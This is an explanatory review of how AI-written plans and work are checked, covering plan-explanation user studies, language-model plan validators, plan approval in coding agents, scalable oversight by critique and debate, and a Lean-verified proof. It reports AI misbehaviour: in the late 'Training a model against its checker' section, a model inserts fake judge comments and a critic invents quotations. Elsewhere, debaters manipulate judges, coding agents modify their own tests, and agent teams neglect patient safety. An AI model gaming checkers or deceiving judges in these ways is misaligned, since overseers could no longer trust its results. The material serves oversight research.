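The three main user studies measured different combinations of users' satisfaction with an explanation, their understanding of the plan, and their ability to notice faults in it. These results can differ because a user may like an explanation without understanding the plan better, or understand the plan and still miss a fault.

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to explore the warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see the alternative plans, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. The study therefore tested whether the highlighting helped, not whether explanations help at all.

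In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had 27 people play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each person saw the robot's route on each of 12 maps that might be out of date, and had to decide whether each route was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. For five points, they could ask for an explanation, which showed differences between their map and the robot's.

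Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), recruited people online to decide which goals a plan should achieve. Each goal had a point value, and better plans earned a larger bonus. The tasks were delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and planning a Mars rover's work. Half the participants could ask why the plan did not achieve a goal, and were told which other goals conflicted with it.

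| Study | Who had explanations | Satisfaction or trust | Understanding or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krarup and colleagues | Everyone, but only 10 of 20 people with highlighting | Median rating of 4 out of 5 with highlighting, 3 without | No measurement |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | All 27 people, on request | Most people reported more trust in the robot | Most people who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly |
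| Eifler and colleagues | 50 of 100 test runs for each task | Average helpfulness of 6 out of 7 for every task | Better plans in two tasks, no significant difference in the third |

The last study gives the best evidence that explanations can improve decisions. In the family task, people with explanations were ahead throughout the session, which lasted up to 30 minutes. In the delivery task, they pulled ahead after about 15 minutes. The rover task had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 in the other two. Their early lead in that task was not statistically significant and had almost disappeared by the end. People who had used the tool before did better at the rover task, so the explanations may take some practice to use.

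The comparison may overstate the benefit of explanations. Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but could not apply the same filter to the other group. The people left in the explanation group may therefore have been more diligent to begin with.

The search-and-rescue study is harder to interpret because it had no group without explanations. People who asked for an explanation may have judged the routes correctly because of it, or they may have done so anyway. Participants asked for explanations about a third of the time when the route was the best on their own map, which suggests that many could not easily tell it was the best.

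None of the three studies tested whether people could find a faulty plan. Chakraborti and colleagues came closest, by warning participants that they would lose 400 points for approving a route the robot could not follow. But the warning was only meant to discourage guessing, and the robot could follow every route in the study.

### Whether explanations expose bad plans

Explanations might make people more willing to approve a plan, whether it is good or bad. The user studies give some reason for concern. People in Eifler and colleagues' study found the explanations about equally helpful in all three tasks, even though the explanations made no clear difference to the rover plans, which an operator who relied on user ratings would not have noticed.

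Explanations can increase the number of correct decisions while also leading reviewers to approve more bad plans. Suppose reviewers see 90 good plans and ten bad ones. Without explanations, they approve 81 of the good plans and four of the bad ones. With explanations, they trust the planner more and approve 87 good plans and six bad ones. They now make 91 correct decisions instead of 87, but they also approve two more bad plans.

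An explanation drawn from the planner's domain model will repeat any mistake in that model, as will a validator that reads it. For example, the rover's planner requires it only to stow its drill at some point before driving. If an engineer asks why the drill is out during a drive, model reconciliation would in effect treat the engineer's belief that the drill must stay in as the mistake. A reviewer with a strong automation bias might accept this, even though the mistake is in the planner's model.

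But an engineer who knows the rover well may recognise the rule as a mistake. In Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 work, the person can reject the correction and have the planner's model changed instead. Contrastive questions can also reveal a missing rule. If the planner's alternative keeps the drill stowed and takes five minutes longer, the engineer can see that the planner left the drill out only to save five minutes, and that nothing in its model forbids this.

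Some practical evidence supports using explanations to check the rules. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users first asked mainly about the planner's model, to make sure it was correct, and then about particular actions once they trusted the model. In Eifler and colleagues' study, 14% of the suggestions from people without explanations were for information about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

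Explaining why an activity was left out of a plan is particularly good at exposing contradictory requests. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes an activity that had to run at the same time as another, even though both needed the same equipment, so no schedule could satisfy both requirements. The Crosscheck tool identified the conflict, and a science planner would probably respond by changing or removing the requirement to run them together. Another activity failed because it needed the drill to be stowed and nothing in the plan stowed it, so someone had to add that step. These examples illustrate how the tool works, but there is no count of how many such mistakes it has caught.

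Wanted activities that are missing from a plan mostly reveal rules that are too strict. If a rule is missing or too lenient, the planner may include a dangerous activity without rejecting anything, and Crosscheck will have nothing to explain. Agrawal and colleagues say users can usually infer a missing constraint when they see an activity in the wrong place. That is plausible for one day of a rover's work, but much less so for a monthly roster with thousands of flights, where the reviewer may never look at the misplaced entry.

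In a better test, researchers would plant errors in plans, as Court and colleagues did with radiotherapy physicists, and give explanations to only half the reviewers. Some errors should be in the domain model, so that the explanations repeat them. Researchers could then count how many bad plans each group approved and how many good ones it rejected.

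## Plans written by language models, checked by people and by programs

Many people now get plans from a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language. Someone can ask for a plan for a week in Venice for a family of four without describing every available action and its effects. An *AI agent*, a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out many actions toward a goal, may then book the trip.

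This convenience makes plans harder to check, because without a domain model a validator has no rules to compare them with. A step such as "find a suitable hotel" has no stated preconditions or effects, and two readers may disagree about which hotels are suitable. The agent also fills in details and may change the plan as it works, so it may not carry out the plan that a person approved. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents, which write and run software, guess at what users left unsaid and may modify their own tests. The engineers who reviewed Claude's Mars drives had a detailed simulation of the rover, but most people who ask an agent for a plan have no comparable simulation.

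### How many plans meet every requirement

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 versions of language models on 467 planning problems, including staff rosters, travel and power dispatch. Each problem included all the necessary information and a checklist that another language model used to mark the plans.

The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting, met 92% of the individual requirements but produced a completely correct plan for only 63% of the problems. If a plan has six requirements and a 92% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it has only a 61% chance of meeting them all. On problems with 15 or more checklist items, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 40%.

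About two-thirds of the model's faulty plans contained a wrong calculation or assignment, and 15% left out a requirement. A reviewer who checks only that a plan mentions every requirement will therefore miss most of the faulty ones. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current scores are probably higher.

Training on checkable problems can also improve a planner. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model on 300 of them, and the share of its plans that were completely correct on a separate travel-planning test rose from 29% to 47%. An earlier batch of about 1,000 problems had brought no clear gain, they think because its checks were too permissive.

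### People reviewing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's. For each of six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action. About half the participants could edit the plans. About half, chosen separately, could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, so some people could do both and some neither.

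Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The table gives the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plans, calculated from the published rates of well-placed trust. The last column covers the people who could only watch.

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without human help |
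|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, 87% of the time on average. Their trust was most clearly misplaced in the currency plan, which put both exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was more reasonable than the researchers' measure implies.

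The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not prevent this, and supervising the agent's actions raised the success rate to only about 23%.

Editing did little good overall. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but only 10% to 13% of the currency tasks ended correctly. People also damaged sound plans. On the alarm task, an unsupervised agent succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time when people could edit it first. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no human involvement, 47% with editing alone, 53% with supervision alone and 56% with both. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

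The currency plan was flawed because it broke an unfamiliar formatting rule, although a tutorial had explained the rule. Participants could earn only five pence for each correct result, and one left most plans alone because "they looked fine". People spending their own money might check more carefully. A newer model would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws would be no easier to see.

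### Plan approval in working products

Several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, have a *plan mode*, in which they propose a plan and wait for approval before changing anything. A plan is much shorter than the code it leads to. One developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* went from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents.

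According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), plan files in open-source projects most often list the steps, the files to change and how to test the result. A plan that lacks any of these probably needs more detail. It is still unknown whether such plans lead to better code.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for an agent that edits Excel spreadsheets (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026). The agent asks questions and then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the plan or run only part of it. In early trials, the agent sometimes tried to change the spreadsheet while it was still planning. The team therefore gave the planning to a separate agent with no editing tools, which prevents early changes more reliably than an instruction to wait.

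Kumar and colleagues had 24 people use the agent with and without plan mode. The participants preferred plan mode and made fewer corrections afterwards, but the finished spreadsheets were not noticeably different. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added plan mode to Excel Copilot.

No public figures appear to exist on how often people approve an agent's plan without changes. The closest evidence concerns individual actions and finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The share was nearly the same, at 61%, among developers who reviewed code carefully.

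Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts of their habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

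Records of finished code suggest that reviewers often intervene very little. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 agent-written contributions that software projects had accepted. In 79% of them, no reviewer left visible feedback or corrections. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, and the sample excludes rejected contributions.

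People may also become less strict with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers who had seen code from two or more agents became more likely to approve it over time, by about nine percentage points for each of three agents. The similar increases could mean that the reviewers had become less strict in general, but all three agents may have improved, and the sample was too small to tell. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at the software company Zup moved at their own pace from approving every edit and command to letting the agent work alone. By default, Zup's agent starts work without showing a plan.

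### One loop of propose, check, report and revise

A program can check a language model's plan if someone first supplies formal rules. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed pairing a language model with external checkers under the name LLM-Modulo, according to *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model suggests plans, the checkers look for faults, and the model tries again.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for people with no training in planning. In one example, a counsellor must take three relatives, here called A, B and C, from a waiting room to a counselling room, and may escort only one at a time. B quarrels with both A and C, so B must not be alone with either.

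VeriPlan extracts these rules from the counsellor's request, and the counsellor confirms them. It then translates the language model's plan into a form that a model checker can read. The checker examines each situation in the plan and reports any broken rule to both the counsellor and the model. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Proposed plan | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take A, then B, then C | B and C are alone in the waiting room during the first trip |
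| 2 | Take B, then A, then C | A and B are alone in the counselling room while the counsellor fetches C |
| 3 | Take B. Take A and bring B back. Take C. Take B again. | No broken rules |

People can easily overlook the need to bring B back. One participant in VeriPlan's user study had never considered returning people to the waiting room until the system suggested it.

VeriPlan stops after three attempts and asks the user to adjust the rules. In the published version of the example, the early attempts fail, and the counsellor relaxes a rule, hoping to escort two people together. That would break the hospital's safety protocol, and it is unnecessary because a plan that follows every rule exists. Three failed attempts by a language model do not prove that the problem is unsolvable. Here, four people can each be in one of two rooms, so a conventional planner could search all 16 arrangements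 almost instantly.

VeriPlan's users relaxed rules with a slider that went up to 100%. The lower the setting, the less likely the software was to include the rule in a check, so it could skip a rule set to 50% in some rounds. Users struggled to understand what the numbers did. One user chose 70% for the rule that nobody could travel without the counsellor, as a way of negotiating with the system.

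U-Define, a later system from mostly the same team, replaces the slider with two categories of constraint. The model checker handles *hard* constraints, such as "include vegetarian options". Another language model handles *soft* ones, such as "keep a relaxing pace", by giving the plan one to five stars. One participant complained that a plan had received five stars despite breaking hard constraints.

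Twelve people tried each system and rated the full version more useful and satisfying than a language model alone. Neither study measured how many of the final plans were correct. Six professionals who tried U-Define, including a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, relied mostly on hard constraints because their work involved regulations, budgets and deadlines.

### Who checks the translation?

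In VeriPlan and U-Define, a language model writes the model checker's rules in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The software translates each rule back into ordinary language, and the user decides whether it is right.

VeriPlan's published list of rule templates shows how easily a formula can be wrong. As printed, the rule for the counselling example forbids B to be in the waiting room with A or C until all four people are there. But all four are there at the start, so the rule stops applying immediately and every plan passes. The rule also doesn't cover the counselling room, where the second plan in the table fails. The mistake may be only in the printed list. A correct rule would require the counsellor to be present whenever B is in a room with A or C.

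The counsellor might not notice such a mistake, because a language model also writes the plain-language version. It could produce "B must not be left alone with A or C", which is what the counsellor meant but not what the formula requires. A better check is to submit a plan that should fail, such as the one from the first round, and see whether the checker rejects it, as Feather did with the Deep Space 1 checker. Some of U-Define's users tried something similar by switching rules on and off to see whether the results changed.

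Lee and colleagues report 83% accuracy for U-Define's translation of rules into formulas. They took 36 rules that users had written and measured how closely the spelling of each formula matched a version by one of the researchers, so the figure is not the share of rules translated correctly. Similar spelling is weak evidence of similar meaning. In this notation, G means "always" and F means "at some point". Changing "G(oven_is_off)" to "F(oven_is_off)" alters one character in 14, so the two are 93% similar, but the second rule lets the oven stay on for most of the day.

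Their list of errors is more informative:

- **Wrong names:** In 13 cases, the software used the wrong name for an action or condition, such as "mom_external_battery_charger" for "mom_takes_battery_charger".
- **Unnecessary detail:** In four cases, it added words to a name.
- **Missing logic:** In four cases, it left out an "and" or an "or". One rule required a snack for the cook during cooking, but the translation accepted a snack at any time.

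If each error was in a different rule, 21 of the 36 translations differed from the researcher's version. Lee and colleagues consider the wrong names easy to correct, and they found no mistakes in words such as "always" and "until". But a checker matches names exactly, so a rule with the wrong name may not apply to the step it was meant to control.

The plan needs translating too, and the published workflow has no step for users to confirm that translation. The translation scored 97% on the same similarity measure in three plans with 55 steps. In one error, "dice tomatoes and basil" was translated as mixing instead of chopping. A checker could then approve or reject a plan that differs from the one on the user's screen.

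Half of U-Define's 12 everyday users said they were frustrated when the system misinterpreted rules or the checker missed violations. They forgave mistakes about preferences much more readily than mistakes about hard rules, which they had expected the system to always enforce.

### When the planner writes its own tests

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes tests along with the plan, so users aren't asked for rules. This planner divides a task into subtasks and specifies what each must produce. Some tests are short programs, while others are instructions for a language model to follow. A cheaper model carries out each subtask and has three attempts to pass every test. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan.

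One problem asks whether some value of *x* can never solve this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0.

The problem asked for numbers that never solve the equation, whatever the value of *a*, and the cheaper model proposed 2 and −2. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is correct. Substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true, so −2 is wrong. A language model given only a general instruction to check the work accepted −2, but one of the planner's own tests caught the error.

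The tests were often much less effective. These results are for a system that used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to do the work. The percentages in the last two columns appear to be shares of all problems.

| Problems | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 58.8% | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| Hard programming | 59.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
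| School mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

On this reading, the tests passed about 94% of the wrong answers in Olympiad mathematics and every wrong answer in school mathematics. They caught most of the wrong programs but also rejected about half of the correct ones. Running a program can expose a fault even if the planner can't fix it. For a mathematics problem, the planner may be able to confirm that the answer is a number but not that it is the right one.

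A long list of passed tests can therefore be misleading. The system ran an average of 11 programmed tests on each Olympiad problem and 14 on each hard programming problem, but it missed far more of the errors on the Olympiad problems.

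## Using AI systems to check work too large for people

When work is too large for a person to read and no validator can settle whether it is right, people can use other AI systems to help them judge it, an approach called *scalable oversight*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The main methods are to have an AI system point out flaws, have two systems argue before a judge, and split the work into parts that people can judge.

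### AI reviewers that point out flaws

Someone who can't find a fault in 10,000 lines of code may still be able to confirm one that a reviewer points out. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT to point out faults in code, and tested it partly on bugs that people had inserted. The method depends on the AI reviewer finding the important faults and on the person being able to tell a real fault from a false alarm.

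OpenAI now uses a more capable reviewer every day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. The reviewer can read the whole project and run the code, whereas most earlier tools read little more than the changed lines. This helps it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

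The team let the reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would not start ignoring it. They wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A comment that would save only two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

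The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These figures suggest that about half the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, although this reviewer comes close.

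Planted errors give a better idea of what AI reviewers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several reviewers helps considerably. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate when the systems' comments were combined.

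### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks one. Each system gains by exposing mistakes in the other's case, so the judge can focus on the points they dispute. If one system calls a bridge design safe and the other replies that a particular beam is too thin, the judge may need to check only that beam. The method assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

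*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on several forms of debate. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and the debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among participants who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others.

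Debate therefore improved accuracy, but random guessing would have given 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human judges with cheap AI ones.

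A skilled debater can also win by manipulating the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative tactic, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so tactics that hadn't been selected this way would probably have less effect. But training a system to win debates would also select for tactics that sway judges.

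In debates between AI systems, the first critique may matter more than the rebuttals that follow. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system solved programming problems and logic puzzles, a second said whether it agreed, and a weaker one judged the solution. Adding the second system raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

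In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked less for itself once it had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an operator could measure whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does, and how much less the judge checks when it has a critique.

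Some researchers have tried less adversarial versions of debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of competing. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest AI judges, but did slightly worse with stronger ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people discuss hard questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. Reading GPT-4's arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when its own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

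### Splitting the work into parts

The simplest way to divide a large checking job is to have people check only the items an AI system is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 AI-written sentences, which had to be judged as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found.

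Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence along with the evidence made them rely on the AI too much. Even the evidence alone stopped helping as they gained practice, so an operator would have to keep measuring whether it still helped.

This success has been hard to repeat on other tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive conversations and unsafe agent plans. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and an AI model on 65.3%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have scored 78%. But across 260 combinations of data and methods, choosing between them by confidence did 0.3 points worse on average than relying only on whichever was more accurate overall.

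People can also split a single task. To judge a long research report, for example, one person might check a calculation while another judges whether an experiment supports the conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current methods assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly, although some parts will remain matters of opinion. Small chances of error also add up over many parts, as they do in plans with many requirements. Two parts may also each pass and still conflict, just as two flights can be fine separately but together leave a pilot too little rest.

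Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI model divide questions into parts and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions, although each gain comes from only about 20 questions. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the model had divided up the topic of a conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

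Shi and colleagues tried a similar method and got a more worrying result. People's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items the AI model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

The same happened with agents' plans. Without help, people failed to recognise about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans as unsafe. They missed 15% when the AI divided up the task and 19% when it showed them possible answers. With help, they also judged more of the safe plans correctly, which suggests that the help made them more willing to call any plan safe. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove the help caused these changes.

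### A proof of 17 million lines

In mathematics, people can approve an enormous piece of AI work while reading almost none of it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release contained only code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument by computer, and no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years.

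The Lean community certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it answered four questions that a mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, had published eight days before the proof appeared:

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it |
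| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got identical proof files |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the two |
| Is every step valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

Only the first question required people to read mathematics, and very little of it. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Readers had to check the formal versions of this statement and of the zeta function's definition, both of which were in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

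The third question matters because a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. If someone had hidden a different definition of the zeta function among the 17 million lines, a trivial fact could have looked like the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could also have added the hypothesis itself as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. The community therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the statement and compared the proved theorem with it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

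Checkers can have bugs too. Lean's own checker once had one, which its developers fixed within four hours, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese account of the verification. Two of the checkers used on this proof have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. One of them checked the whole file in just over three minutes.

The approval doesn't depend on how Claude found the proof or on whether anyone understands it. Certificates give solvers the same advantage on a far smaller scale. The community still hopes mathematicians will explain the proof's new ideas.

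Most of the work people give to agents can't be specified so briefly and exactly. If someone asks an agent to make an online shop faster "without breaking anything", they can't prove it succeeded without writing down everything the shop should do, including how it handles refunds, old browsers and customers who press a button twice. That description could be as long as the program, and people would have to check it too. A planner's domain model is in between, short enough to check but incomplete.

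How an agent reaches its result can also matter, although any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis will do. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI models that solved science test problems by shortcuts. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step in such a solution is correct, so a program that looks for wrong steps would find none. When the researchers used such a program to detect shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one.

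### Agents that check one another

Teams of agents can check each other's work, but this is less reliable than it sounds. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95% brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

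Teams gave less weight to safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on a different task.

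The researchers tried several ways to close the gap, with about 30 runs of most combinations:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A reviewer must approve each programmer's work | Did not reliably help |
| Reviewers must also consider the safety of the whole system | Did not reliably help |
| All agents share a group chat | Helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task |
| The manager writes a safety document | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
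| One programmer leads on safety and may change any file | Helped most models on the sepsis task, but unevenly |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Most reliable, but left an 8-point gap for one model on the news task |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

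The safety lead probably worked better than the reviewers because it was responsible for the finished program and could repair any part of it. The reviewers approved one piece at a time and could only ask for changes. Similarly, Southwest's two repair programs could each produce a reasonable plan, but nobody made sure the plans fitted together.

Agents that run on the same model may also share blind spots. Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of two different AI models overlapped more (a correlation of 0.60) than those of a model and people (0.41). In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion among seven AI judges raised their accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges were based on a mixture of models, but did not help when they were all copies of one model. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test mixed teams, so it is unclear whether reviewers based on another model would have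 done better.

### Training a model against its checker

An ordinary planner can exploit a badly written rule, for example by having a rover stow its drill, take it out again and then drive. But the planner doesn't learn from the validator's results, and the wording of a plan can't affect the validator's arithmetic. Developers often train language models, however, by rewarding answers that a checker approves. If the checker makes mistakes, the model can learn to produce answers that exploit them, which is called *reward hacking*.

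Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this with difficult mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge set the model's rewards without having the correct answers. The researchers had the answers, so they could compare the model's rewards with its accuracy. As training continued, the rewards rose while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

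The team then trained the model to play two roles, one solving the problem and the other criticising the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer fell after reaching its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small gain over training without the critic, because a developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

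The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Telling it to be honest made no lasting difference, because the training rewarded it for winning. The experiment used problems with definite answers, and a judge may be easier to fool about work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

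A proof checker is much harder to exploit in this way, because persuasive writing has no effect on it. The remaining weaknesses are an error in the statement being proved, a bug in the checker, and code that interferes with the check. The Lean community guarded against interference by checking an exported copy of the Riemann proof that could not run any code.

OpenAI uses different checkers for training its coding agent and for reviewing finished code. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a training checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, but developers would soon ignore a reviewer that did the same. Using one checker for both could also teach the agent to write overcautious code that satisfies the checker but annoys people.

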